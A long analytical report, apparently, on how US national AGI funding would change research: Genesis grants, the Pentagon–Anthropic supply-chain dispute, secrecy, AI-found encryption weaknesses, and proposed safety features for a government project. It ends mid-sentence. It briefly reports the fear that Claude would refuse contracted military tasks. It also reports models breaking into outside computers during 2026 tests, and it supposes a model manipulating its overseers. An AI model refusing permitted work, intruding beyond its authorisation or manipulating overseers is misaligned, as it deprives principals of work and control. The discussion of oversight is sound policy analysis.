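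The Genesis Mission still funds basic science. *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026), an article on the Chinese business and technology site Huxiu, reports that universities lead 168 of the first 278 projects and that many concern particle physics, cosmology or quantum research. Cosmologists can therefore keep studying cosmology, but their proposals have to use AI. This is a milder change than replacing cosmology with weapons research, though it puts researchers at a disadvantage if their best idea needs a new telescope or theory worked out by hand.

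Tight budgets may already be affecting training. A researcher at the University of North Carolina told Liu that his computer science department had limited its intake to three graduate research scholars from 2024 because it lacked funds. That limit predates the 2027 request, and one department is not a national trend. But if larger cuts have the same effect, fewer people will learn to do AI research outside companies, and the loss will outlast the budget year.

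The short first phase of Genesis grants worries some scientists. Huxiu reports that teams have nine months before a review, and that the director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory expects about one project in ten to reach the second phase. First-phase awards are $500,000 to $750,000, and second-phase awards were due to be $6 million to $15 million over three years. A team that advances could therefore receive 8 to 30 times its first grant, which gives it a strong reason to choose work that can show a result within nine months.

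The scheme also sensibly lets the government try many ideas before spending more on the best. At these prices, 277 first-phase projects cost at most about $208 million. This works well for a project that can show early signs of success, such as software to speed up an existing calculation, but badly for a new theory or an instrument that takes a year to build. A US doctorate usually takes at least five years, so a student who started on a first-phase grant would need other money for most of it.

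Prometheus, an effort to use AI to design, build and run nuclear reactors, was the only project in the July group to receive second-phase money straight away. It received $60 million over three years and has clear targets, including at least doubling the speed of the process. One award proves little, but reviewers can judge a target like this far more easily than a search for new ideas about intelligence.

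After the first reviews, it will be clearer whether the short cycles change scientists' choices. One could compare the projects that advance with those that stop to see whether the winners mostly adapted existing methods. A fairer test would also follow the rejected teams for several years, since the Bakers' work looked much more important in 1997 than in 1976.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

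The Defense Department began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The department later wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that Anthropic refused two uses, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The dispute is mainly about how the military may use a finished model, but it also concerns how companies train models, because Anthropic builds some of its restrictions into Claude.

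In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed using the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct industrial production, to make Anthropic provide its technology. Days later he announced that the company was a supply-chain risk. Croxton (2026) notes in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* that the label usually goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments. Trump also ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The company sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws.

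In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it and had denied it a proper hearing. The National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had argued that Anthropic could secretly access its models after delivery, but later abandoned that claim. Lin accepted that the department could choose any supplier, but she objected to the wider penalties. She thought it implausible that officials feared sabotage while they were discussing the use of Mythos, Anthropic's newer model, for sensitive work.

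A federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon on 25 September in the case about the other law. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the law depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the judges thought the department could reasonably fear that the company would design Claude to refuse military tasks the contract allowed. The ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in defence work, but doesn't ban Claude from the rest of the government.

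The two rulings can stand together because the Washington judges did not dispute Lin's conclusions about the other law. The Washington ruling may not be final. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) judged a rehearing likely, because the full court had overturned panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

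The Pentagon reasonably wants to know what a system will do during an operation. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), from the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, argues that an essential supplier creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses. A commander can't pause a mission to negotiate with a company. This is a good reason to test the model or buy another one, but a weaker reason to stop every defence contractor from using Claude in its work for the department.

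Seventeen former national security officials warned the appeals court about the effect on research and development. They said no company can keep a promise to develop AI safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes may lead to exclusion, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. It is too early to know whether developers will abandon safeguards. OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance and using its technology to direct autonomous weapons, as Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports. If so, the Pentagon accepts some such limits, and the difference from Anthropic's case may lie in their exact wording or in who decides whether a use breaks them.

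Anthropic could afford to refuse because it had many other customers. Its 2025 agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million, about 0.25% of its annual revenue at the October 2026 rate. Its record share sale came less than two months after it lost the appeal. SRI had no such protection when DARPA lost interest in robots. A developer that got most of its income from a national programme would be closer to SRI's position, and the government could change the developer's research without threatening to blacklist it.

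State demands could eventually extend to how models are trained. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, who spent several years on the technical side of a frontier company, imagines the government getting a model that refuses some military requests and then demanding one that doesn't. The company replies that no such product exists and that the government can't specify one, because nobody fully understands how a model's refusals relate to its other abilities. The scenario is speculative, but it identifies a practical difference between AI and most military equipment. Removing a restriction from a model may require new research whose result the buyer can't describe in advance.

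### How commercial money steers research

Private funders can be just as impatient as the state. IBM had turned against broad support for AI by about 1960, while ARPA paid for it through the following decade. The Bakers left IBM in 1979 because they thought it was too slow to turn speech recognition into simple products, and joined an Exxon-owned company. Exxon left the business less than three years later. The Bakers' next company, Dragon Systems, survived on product sales, custom work and government contracts, and might have failed if it had depended on any one of them.

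Today's companies concentrate on work that improves products or speeds up their own research. jhallard describes a feedback loop in which a popular model brings in more users, their requests become training data, and the next model gets better at what those users do. Coding is especially attractive because customers will pay for it and a better coding model helps the company's own programmers. An AI system to monitor a rare disease offers neither advantage.

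Some evidence suggests that commercial AI research is narrower than academic research. *A Narrowing of AI Research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020) analysed the topics of AI papers and found that companies covered a smaller range than universities and specialised in methods that need large amounts of data and computing. Companies also published less on health applications and on AI's effects on society. The comparison can't show that company money caused the difference, because researchers who already prefer large-scale methods may choose to work where they can get the computing power. It also leaves out unpublished work, which includes much of what companies do.

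State funding could widen the choice of topics, depending on which part of the government pays. The NSF can support a subject that no customer wants yet. A defence programme that has promised three machines is probably narrower than the commercial market, where hospitals, banks, programmers and schoolchildren all want different things. Officials can also redirect research for political reasons, as Congress did during the Vietnam War, while companies respond to sales and investors' confidence.

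Public money helped sustain research on neural networks before private companies paid to develop them on a large scale. In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which gets much of its money from governments, began supporting a small group led by Geoffrey Hinton, when most AI researchers preferred other methods. Hinton's students used a neural network to win a major image-recognition contest in 2012, and Google bought his new company the following year.

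A crash programme for AGI would probably support unfashionable ideas less than the Canadian grants did. A government trying to beat a rival by a certain date would put most of its money into the method that already worked best, much as companies do now. It could set aside part of the budget for other approaches, with no milestones for several years, but managers would face pressure to take that money back whenever the main project fell behind. The Special Competitive Studies Project's plan for several parallel AGI projects would protect other approaches better, provided the projects use different methods and no single official can cancel them all.

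## How would national funding change what is published and who may do the work?

National funding would not automatically make AGI research secret. The US government pays for more than half of the research at American universities, and most of those researchers publish their results and work with foreign colleagues. But a programme to win a race for AGI would probably be secret, because officials would treat its results as military information. It would then have trouble hiring the many top researchers in the field who are not US citizens.

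### When can the government keep research secret?

Ordinary classification is the US government's legal tool for secrecy that depends most on who paid for the work. Executive Order 13526, signed in 2009, lets an authorised official classify information if its release could reasonably be expected to damage national security. But the government must own or control the information, or someone must have produced it for the government. Research in a government laboratory and most work under a defence contract meet that test, but a training method that a company developed at its own expense normally doesn't.

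Congress made a stricter rule for nuclear weapons. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and its 1954 replacement, information about how to design them or make their explosive material is secret from the moment anyone produces it, unless the government declassifies it. This applies regardless of who paid for the work. Lawyers call such information "born secret". In 2001 the Department of Energy used the Act to classify details of an Australian company's laser method for enriching uranium.

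The courts have never fully tested this rule. In 1979 the government obtained an order stopping The Progressive magazine from publishing Howard Morland's article on the hydrogen bomb. Morland had no clearance and had worked from public sources and interviews. The government dropped the case after other publications printed similar information.

No law makes AI research secret from the moment it is created. Congress could pass one, but it would struggle to define which ideas the law covered. Hardly anyone outside weapons work needs to know how to set off a hydrogen bomb, whereas thousands of companies and students use the basic methods for training AI models.

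The government can issue a secrecy order under the Invention Secrecy Act only after an inventor applies for a patent. Each order lasts a year and can be renewed, and disobeying one is punishable by up to two years in prison. AI companies can avoid these orders by keeping their methods as trade secrets.

Export controls apply when controlled technology goes abroad and when someone shows it to a foreign national inside the United States, which the law treats as an export to that person's country. Permanent residents are exempt, and so is most research intended for publication. In January 2025 the Biden administration extended the controls to the weights of the most powerful closed models, but the Trump administration abandoned the rule that May, before companies had to comply.

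Since 1985, National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189) has directed agencies to leave federally funded fundamental research unrestricted. If officials think the results are too dangerous to publish, they must classify them, unless a statute allows some other restriction. Fundamental research means basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish. It excludes proprietary research and product development. A university team's work under a Genesis grant would usually qualify, but a frontier company's work on its next model probably would not, even with public money, because the company doesn't ordinarily publish it. A president could withdraw the directive without asking Congress.

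The effect of public money therefore depends on how the government pays:

| How the state pays | Usual effect on publication | Usual effect on staff |
|---|---|---|
| Grant to a university | Researchers publish | Foreign nationals can take part |
| Classified contract with a company | Government decides what the project's staff may publish | Those staff need clearances |
| Purchase of an existing AI service | Company decides | Little change, unless the work is classified |
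| Shares, a loan or a guarantee | Company decides, unless the deal sets conditions | None, unless the deal sets conditions |
| State laboratory | Depends on the project; even weapons laboratories publish much of their science | Clearances for classified projects |

The conditions could also become stricter over time. In jhallard's nationalisation scenario, the government guarantees a struggling developer's computing contracts and later demands board seats and more classified work in return.

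### What companies already withhold

In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and their competitors were free to use it. In March 2023, OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, hardware, training data and methods, citing competition and safety. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind was waiting six months to publish papers it considered strategic. Developers averaged about 40 points out of 100 in 2025 on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, down from 58 a year earlier.

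A secret national programme would therefore end less openness now than it would have in 2017. Frontier companies still publish safety tests and some research, and they let a few outside specialists examine models before release. Developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba also release model weights, and a US programme couldn't make those weights secret again.

### What classification would add

Companies already punish leaks. Their employees sign confidentiality agreements, and stealing trade secrets is a federal crime. But a company can publish its results whenever it likes, whereas a researcher with classified results needs the government's permission. A researcher who discloses defence secrets can face ten years in prison, even if they believed the public needed to know.

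Commercial secrets also spread when people change jobs. A researcher who moves from OpenAI to Anthropic can't lawfully take files but will remember which approaches failed, and California doesn't enforce agreements that stop people from joining a competitor. By contrast, someone who has held a clearance must protect classified information for life and often has to submit related writing for review.

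Classification lasts much longer than most advantages in AI. If an official can't name an earlier date, the 2009 order sets declassification at ten years, or up to 25 for more sensitive material. A commercial secret often loses its value within months, as competitors catch up.

The greatest scientific loss would probably be checks by outside experts. An expert who wanted to repeat a safety test would need a security clearance and a reason to see the model, and would need permission to publish an objection. Officials could still appoint cleared reviewers, but this would let them choose their own critics.

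### The costs of compartmentalisation

General Groves applied compartmentalisation to most of the Manhattan Project, so that each worker learned only what the task required. This did little harm in routine work. At one Oak Ridge uranium plant, young women adjusted dials to keep needles in the right range without knowing what their machines made. According to the officer who oversaw the plant, the women beat a team of scientists in a production contest because the scientists kept stopping to investigate small fluctuations.

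The rule was dangerous when workers had to use their judgement. The staff at Oak Ridge didn't know that water makes it easier for enriched uranium to start a chain reaction, and they were preparing to store unsafe quantities of the uranium in solution. Emilio Segrè, a physicist visiting from Los Alamos, noticed the problem. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran Los Alamos, sent Richard Feynman to explain it. Feynman later wrote that he had to insist on telling the staff how neutrons behave, because they couldn't make the plant safe without knowing this.

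Secrecy also slowed the adoption of a useful method. The physicist Philip Abelson was enriching uranium for the Navy by passing it between hot and cold pipes, but Roosevelt had kept the Navy out of the main project. Oppenheimer didn't learn how far Abelson had got until 1944. He then recommended the method to Groves, who built a plant that summer to supply slightly enriched uranium to the other enrichment plants. Leo Szilard, a physicist who had often clashed with Groves, claimed after the war that compartmentalisation had delayed the bomb by about 18 months. Nobody can verify his estimate, and he had reasons to make it high.

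Groves made an exception for Los Alamos, where Oppenheimer persuaded him to let scientists discuss the whole problem at a weekly meeting. This helped physicists, chemists and explosives experts work together, but it also helped spies. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, who both worked there, gave the Soviet Union details of the plutonium bomb, so Soviet intelligence knew more about the weapon than most of the Americans building it.

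Training a frontier model is more like the work at Los Alamos, because engineers have to connect what they learn about data, chips and test results. A programme could withhold most information from its data centre operators without much harm. Separating safety researchers from the people who train the model would be riskier, because each group might see only part of a fault.

### The NSA and the academic cryptographers

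The National Security Agency (NSA) reads foreign governments' messages and protects the US government's own. Until the 1970s it had little competition in cryptography, the science of codes. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published a way for strangers to agree on a secret key over an open line. A year later three researchers at MIT devised RSA, an encryption method that still protects much of the internet. NSA officials feared that foreign governments would adopt codes the agency couldn't break.

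In July 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, warned an engineering society that its cryptography conferences might violate arms export rules. The agency said he had written as a private citizen. MIT's researchers stopped mailing out their paper until lawyers had looked into the matter. At a conference that October, the Stanford professor Martin Hellman presented two of his students' work himself, because the university's lawyer thought a professor would be safer than a student if the government prosecuted.

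The NSA also tried to influence who paid for the research. In 1977 its officials told the NSF that only the NSA had authority to fund cryptography. The NSF's lawyers found no law that said this, but the NSF let the NSA comment on proposals. In 1980 the NSF told Leonard Adleman, one of RSA's inventors, that it would not fund part of his next project because the NSA wanted to. Adleman refused the NSA's money because he feared the agency would control his results and stop him from publishing them. The NSF eventually paid for the work.

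In 1978 the government placed secrecy orders on two cryptographic inventions, one by George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, and the other by a private group in Seattle. It withdrew both orders within months after protests. Meanwhile, the Justice Department had advised that requiring scientists to get an export licence before publishing unclassified cryptography would probably violate constitutional free speech protections.

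The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then sought a compromise. In 1981 a study group that included academics and the NSA proposed a voluntary review, in which authors could send the agency their papers before publication and could ignore its advice. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he thought even voluntary review would restrain research. The NSA asked for few changes, and by 1982 the conflict had largely died down. That year a National Academy of Sciences panel recommended strict control of a few narrow subjects and openness for the rest, an approach that shaped NSDD-189.

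The review worked partly because authors could refuse. Most had university jobs, and the NSF was an alternative source of money. Researchers in a national AGI programme would have neither protection if the same government employed them, paid for their computers and decided what they could publish.

### Who could work on a secret programme?

MacroPolo, a US think tank, studied researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. Of those working at US institutions, 38% had earned their first degree in China, 37% in the United States and the rest in other countries. First degrees are an imperfect measure of birthplace because some people study abroad, and the sample leaves out company researchers who don't publish. But the figures suggest that well over half of the leading AI researchers in the United States came from abroad.

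A US security clearance normally requires citizenship. Naturalised citizens can apply, but relatives or property abroad may delay or prevent approval. A citizens-only programme would therefore exclude many foreign-born researchers and wait months for checks on the others. Few of those excluded would otherwise have gone home soon. A study by the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, found that 87 of 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who worked at US institutions in 2019 were still at US institutions in 2025.

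Governments can make exceptions when they want someone badly enough. Enrico Fermi, an Italian, was legally an enemy alien for most of 1942. He still led the team that produced the first controlled nuclear chain reaction that December, and he became a US citizen only in 1944. Groves also cleared Oppenheimer over security officers' objections to his communist connections. A modern programme could give foreign researchers similar waivers, but officials would have to defend any waiver that let in a spy, and Fuchs's case would make them cautious.

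China has restricted travel by some of its AI researchers without first funding their work. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2025 that officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. The following month, The Information reported that some employees of DeepSeek, which had no outside investors at the time, had handed in their passports.

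A secret programme could also lose people who qualified for it. jhallard argues that much of what makes a frontier company successful is tacit knowledge, the skill and judgement that staff never write down. He imagines three or four important people leaving within a month, starting with safety researchers who object to what the government wants. Their colleagues would then have to reorganise and learn to run fragile systems they didn't build. Many leading researchers are rich enough to leave on principle. Clearances would also prevent cleared staff from discussing some problems with uncleared colleagues.

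His scenario is a thought experiment, but research on other technologies supports the part about tacit knowledge. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories trying to build a new type of laser and found that none had succeeded from published papers alone, without contact with someone who had already built one. The US nuclear weapons programme later lost the ability to make a secret warhead material called Fogbank, because it had kept few records and nearly all the experts had retired or left. AI companies may be less vulnerable, since version control software records every change to their code and AI models now help write it. Even so, a state that took a company's weights and lost its researchers might have trouble building the next model.

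### The unpublished review framework

The framework for the US government's voluntary 30-day review of new models met its deadline of 1 August 2026, but the White House did not release it. Constantin (2026) explains in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the framework is unclassified, although the tests and the thresholds for applying them are classified. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

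In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked for the secret AI review framework to be published. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the White House had shown the framework to selected companies but generally not to smaller or open-source developers. A small company may not know whether the government expects to see its model, while its largest competitors have had a chance to suggest changes to the framework.

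The non-profit group Protect Democracy requested the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and sued to get them. The government soon released 132 pages but blacked out nearly all the substance, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported that outsiders didn't know which models it covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

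Officials have a good reason to hide the test questions, since a developer could train its model to pass them. A list of dangerous capabilities might also help an attacker. But neither reason explains why a company can't read the unclassified rules that apply to it. Because of the secrecy, outsiders also can't judge whether officials treat companies equally.

### The encryption findings of late 2026

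One week of announcements about encryption allowed a rare comparison between published and withheld AI research. On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on lattice-based encryption, a family of methods meant to resist future quantum computers. Its unreleased Claude models had found a new theoretical attack. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the company showed its results to outside cryptographers and the US government before publishing them.

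Outsiders could therefore judge the danger. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel of 21 researchers, found that the number of quantum operations needed to break today's encryption this way has at least 302 digits, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026). But even a few days of secrecy had caused trouble, as rumours of a breakthrough spread before publication. Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had seen a draft, asked why Anthropic had left people like him to reassure the public, according to The Block's *A complete nothingburger* (2026).

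Two days later the NSA announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting encryption already in use. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) notes that the NSA did not name the companies or the affected methods. A US official said the warning concerned a different discovery from the one Anthropic had published, according to *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* (Hindustan Times). Britain's cyber agency called the discovery new and valid. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency had learned of it through classified channels and referred questions about the missing details to the NSA.

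On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic said their researchers had independently found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the companies had consulted the government on "what to disclose and when".

The government may also have tried to stop the research. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their work on cryptography and to limit any further work to a small team coordinating closely with the agency. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, says the request came weeks before the public warning. Cornelißen (2026), in *NSA bat OpenAI und Anthropic um Forschungspause*, adds that the Financial Times carried the same report and that neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed or denied it by 4 December.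 OpenAI had reportedly already isolated its cryptography research from the rest of the company.

If the reports are correct, the request went further than the 1981 review scheme, which covered finished papers, because it would decide who could do the research at all. Nobody has reported a secrecy order or any other legal compulsion. The usual legal tools would be poorly suited to this case, because the companies paid for the work themselves and apparently had not sought a patent. But companies that need export licences and government reviews of their models have good reasons to agree even when the law doesn't require it.

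The case for withholding the details is strong, because an attacker could use them and organisations can protect themselves without them by switching to existing replacements. The NSA's guidance lists the methods that operators of sensitive government systems should remove, and keeps the new lattice-based standards. Software researchers also commonly give a manufacturer time to repair a flaw before they publish it. The argument is weaker for a fault in an AI system that nobody knows how to fix, since outside researchers might find a solution.

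Secrecy still made the threat harder to judge. The NSA called the threat significant, but its joint statement with two other US agencies said it was not immediate or widespread. Outside experts could only guess which methods were at risk, and the price of Bitcoin plunged. The chief executive of Cloudflare, a large internet infrastructure company, confirmed that he had been briefed but said he couldn't give all the details yet, according to WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*.

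A state programme would probably publish less than the companies did. The NSA has reportedly spent months running its own tests of encryption standards with AI and has kept the results secret. It has a further reason for secrecy, because it reads other countries' messages and can use weaknesses in their encryption to do so.

### Does secrecy still work if AI can rediscover the results?

Joshua Achiam, formerly OpenAI's chief futurist, said in a talk released in November that secrecy will protect organisations less than it used to. HeadTopics' *AI時代は「技術を隠す」戦略が通用しない？* summarises the reasoning: a rival that can find a technology with its own AI doesn't need to steal it.

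People rediscovered secret results long before AI could help, and cryptography has some well-documented cases:

| Result | Found in secret | Found openly | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The key-exchange method of Diffie and Hellman | 1974, British intelligence | 1976 | 2 years |
| RSA | 1973, British intelligence | 1977 | 4 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis, a way of attacking ciphers | 1974, IBM, which kept it secret after consulting the NSA | 1990 | 16 years |

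Secrecy lasted a long time in only one of these cases. The list leaves out any result that is still secret, so it probably makes rediscovery look faster than it usually is.

OpenAI and Anthropic independently found weaknesses in time for the same NSA warning, which suggests that the delay is now shorter. But they may not have found the same weakness. Both companies also have some of the world's best models, so their experience is weak evidence of what a less capable laboratory could do.

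How long the protection lasts depends mainly on how long a rival takes to build a good enough model and how long that model then takes to find the result. jhallard put the US lead over Chinese developers at about seven months in early 2026. If the Americans made their discovery in autumn 2026 and a Chinese model took another six months to search, China would have the result by late 2027. The six months is only a guess, and the search could take a week or fail altogether. Cloudflare plans to finish upgrading its systems by the end of 2027, but Britain's timetable gives its highest-priority systems until the end of 2030.

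A public warning about a weakness can help a rival find it. Rivals now know that some encryption in current use has a new weakness, and the Financial Times' sources said it was not in the common 2,048-bit version of RSA. Stopping publication can also reveal a secret. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing work on uranium fission, and he urged Stalin to start a bomb project.

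Rediscovery is a much smaller threat to other kinds of secrets. A rival can't deduce a model's weights by reasoning, because producing similar ones takes a great deal of computing. Training methods fall in between, since an AI might suggest the right idea but someone would still have to pay for the experiments that confirm it. Stealing weights or methods may be cheaper than reproducing them. Classifying a document does not secure the computer that holds it, and OpenAI and Anthropic reach only about the third of RAND's five security levels, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Daily Sabah.

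The usual ten years of classification looks far too long for mathematical results if rivals can find the same results in a year or two. Foreign governments would then know about a weakness that most American researchers still could not discuss.

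## Would a national programme be more careful than competing companies?

A national programme could be more careful than competing companies if it had no domestic rivals, didn't need sales and answered to people with the power to stop it. It could also be less careful, because a government that pays for AGI to stay ahead of another state has a strong reason not to slow down. In 2026 several companies' AI systems broke into other organisations' computers. Two of the companies then delayed some of their work, but President Trump rejected a slowdown.

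### Why one programme might be safer

Joe Benton, who resigned from an Anthropic safety team in September 2026, wrote that safety researchers feel their companies are "trapped in a race to build superintelligence". The Korea Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to give safety measures* (2026) quotes his reasoning that if one company stops, less conscientious people take its place. A national programme that absorbed every US developer would remove this worry within the country, but if the government left the companies running, a state laboratory would be one more competitor.

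A national programme also wouldn't have to release a model to earn money, so it could test one for as long as it liked. This helps most if the danger comes from customers, such as a terrorist who wants help with a weapon, and less if a model can do harm before release. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model over concerns* lists 2026 cases in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta broke into outside organisations, mostly during the companies' own cybersecurity tests. A government laboratory would have to run such tests too.

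Aschenbrenner expects a government project mainly because it would improve security. A merged programme would have fewer sets of model weights to guard and could draw on the intelligence agencies. But a thief could then steal the country's best work by breaking into just one place.

Supporters also argue that voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive. This accountability works only if voters and legislators know what the programme is doing. Most of Congress funded the Manhattan Project without knowing what it was.

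### Safety features for a government project

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, interviewed specialists in AI safety and governance and set out how a US government project could reduce its risks. She takes no position on whether the government should start one. She recommends seven features:

| Feature | What the project would do | Reason |
|---|---|---|
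| Information escalation | Make technical staff report dangerous abilities, and protect those who dissent | Staff who work with a model will notice trouble before leaders do |
| Pause protocols | Set limits in advance and let staff halt training | There may be no time to debate once a threat appears |
| Board oversight | Give civilian technical experts a binding vote | Leaders in a race will be tempted to accept too much risk |
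| Audit and risk monitoring | Keep the people who measure risk separate from those who manage it | Managers tend to favour optimistic estimates |
| Geopolitics division | Track rivals and plan for theft, military threats and internal power grabs | Other states may react before AGI is finished |
| Verification project | Develop ways to check compliance with a treaty | States won't accept limits they can't check |
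| Automated research plan | Limit what AI may do in research without approval | AI could speed up the work beyond people's ability to supervise it |

Reports would be due at regular intervals, whenever the computing power used for a model grew by a set factor, and whenever a model showed an ability on a prepared list. For urgent warnings, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, the system that US agencies use to alert the president to a crisis. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time it took critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than an hour.

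Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run, as any worker on a Toyota production line can pull a cord to stop the line. A designated colleague who had no contact with the model would carry out the order, in case the model had learned to manipulate people. Longer halts would need approval from more senior officials, and the board would decide whether to resume. A saboteur could also use the rule to stop the work, but only briefly without senior approval.

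The developers would have to present a safety case at certain points in a model's development, including before training begins and before their own staff start using the model. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the next step is safe enough. Nuclear regulators already demand something similar from reactor designers, who must show that they expect a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years. The board would need more than a simple majority to let work continue. Since nobody yet knows how to write a convincing safety case for a model much more advanced than today's, Hastings-Woodhouse concludes that a project following these rules would probably have to pause.

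She thinks a single project would have one clear advantage over companies, because it could adopt one set of limits without worrying that the least careful developer would pull ahead. As an example of the problem, she cites Anthropic's safety policy, which at the time let the company lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was outpacing it.

Most of these features don't need state ownership. Congress could require companies to produce safety cases, protect dissent and undergo independent audits. A government project wouldn't adopt these features automatically either. A president who wanted AGI quickly might resist a board with a binding vote, and could avoid its control if he or she had the power to dismiss its members. The plan therefore relies on Congress creating the board by law and then defending it in an emergency.

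### Would a national programme make states race faster?

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that the beliefs that might lead the US to race for superintelligence also imply that racing is extremely dangerous. Their argument about other states runs roughly as follows:

1. The US government believes superintelligence would give it a decisive military advantage, so it starts a crash programme.
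2. China's government believes the same thing and sees the programme as a threat to its survival.
3. China speeds up its own work or prepares to attack the American project.
4. The United States responds by spending less time on testing.
5. War becomes more likely, and so does the loss of control over whatever system the winner builds.

They add that victory could damage American democracy, because a small group would control the decisive weapon.

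The opening steps assume that superintelligence would be decisive and that both governments think so. If China's leaders mainly want AI to spread through their economy, as the Cairo Review argues, an American programme might worry them less, or it might change their priorities. The next step assumes that China can go faster, but a shortage of advanced chips already limits its developers, and fear alone would not increase the supply. The fourth step assumes that the United States would respond to a threat by hurrying, although a country with a long lead could use some of that time to work on safety.

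In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought argue that merging the Western projects would end the race between them and might lengthen their lead over China by pooling chips and researchers. But it might also alarm China into trying harder, so they find the overall effect on racing unclear. They are also unsure about the effect on security, because a merged project would be easier to guard but more tempting to attack. They lean against a single project mainly because it would concentrate power.

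Katzke and Futerman think cooperation is possible because they see the contest as a trust dilemma, not the prisoner's dilemma that Levin and Maas describe. In a trust dilemma, each state would rather have neither side race than win the race itself, and it races only because it expects the other to. Inspections could then solve the problem by showing each side that the other had stopped. Leaders who thought they could win safely would not be in a trust dilemma, so the argument depends on both governments taking the risk of losing control of AGI seriously.

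A preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, models a race between two players. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, the outcome depends on the gap between the players, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control, and doubt about whether the prize exists. In one outcome, the leader pauses while the follower rushes to catch up. In the model, convincing the follower that a catastrophe would be very harmful ends this situation, but cutting its supply of chips doesn't. The larger the winner's advantage, the fewer agreements are worth making. Trump has said, "Whoever wins AI, wins", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said of a Chinese lead that "Nothing else would matter".

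### Sabotage and war

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, warns that rivals would try to stop a Manhattan Project for superintelligence. A state that feared permanent defeat could spy on the project, secretly sabotage its training runs, hack its power supply or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors think the threat of such attacks could deter every major power from seeking dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

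This kind of deterrence requires each state to know roughly how close its rivals are to AGI. An attack must also cause a long enough delay to be worth the risk, and each side must believe that a limited strike won't start a full war. Large data centres are easy to find, but a state could hide several smaller ones, and outsiders can't see whether a new training method has brought AGI much closer. A government that misread the signs might attack a project that was far from success.

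The security that people want from a national programme could undermine deterrence by sabotage. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, point out that this kind of deterrence needs security strong enough to keep terrorists out but weak enough for states to see and disrupt each other's work. A programme that reached RAND's highest security level would be harder to disrupt secretly, so a frightened rival would have to choose between accepting defeat and using missiles.

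Barnett and Scher, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, rated four possible futures by how much of each major risk they carry:

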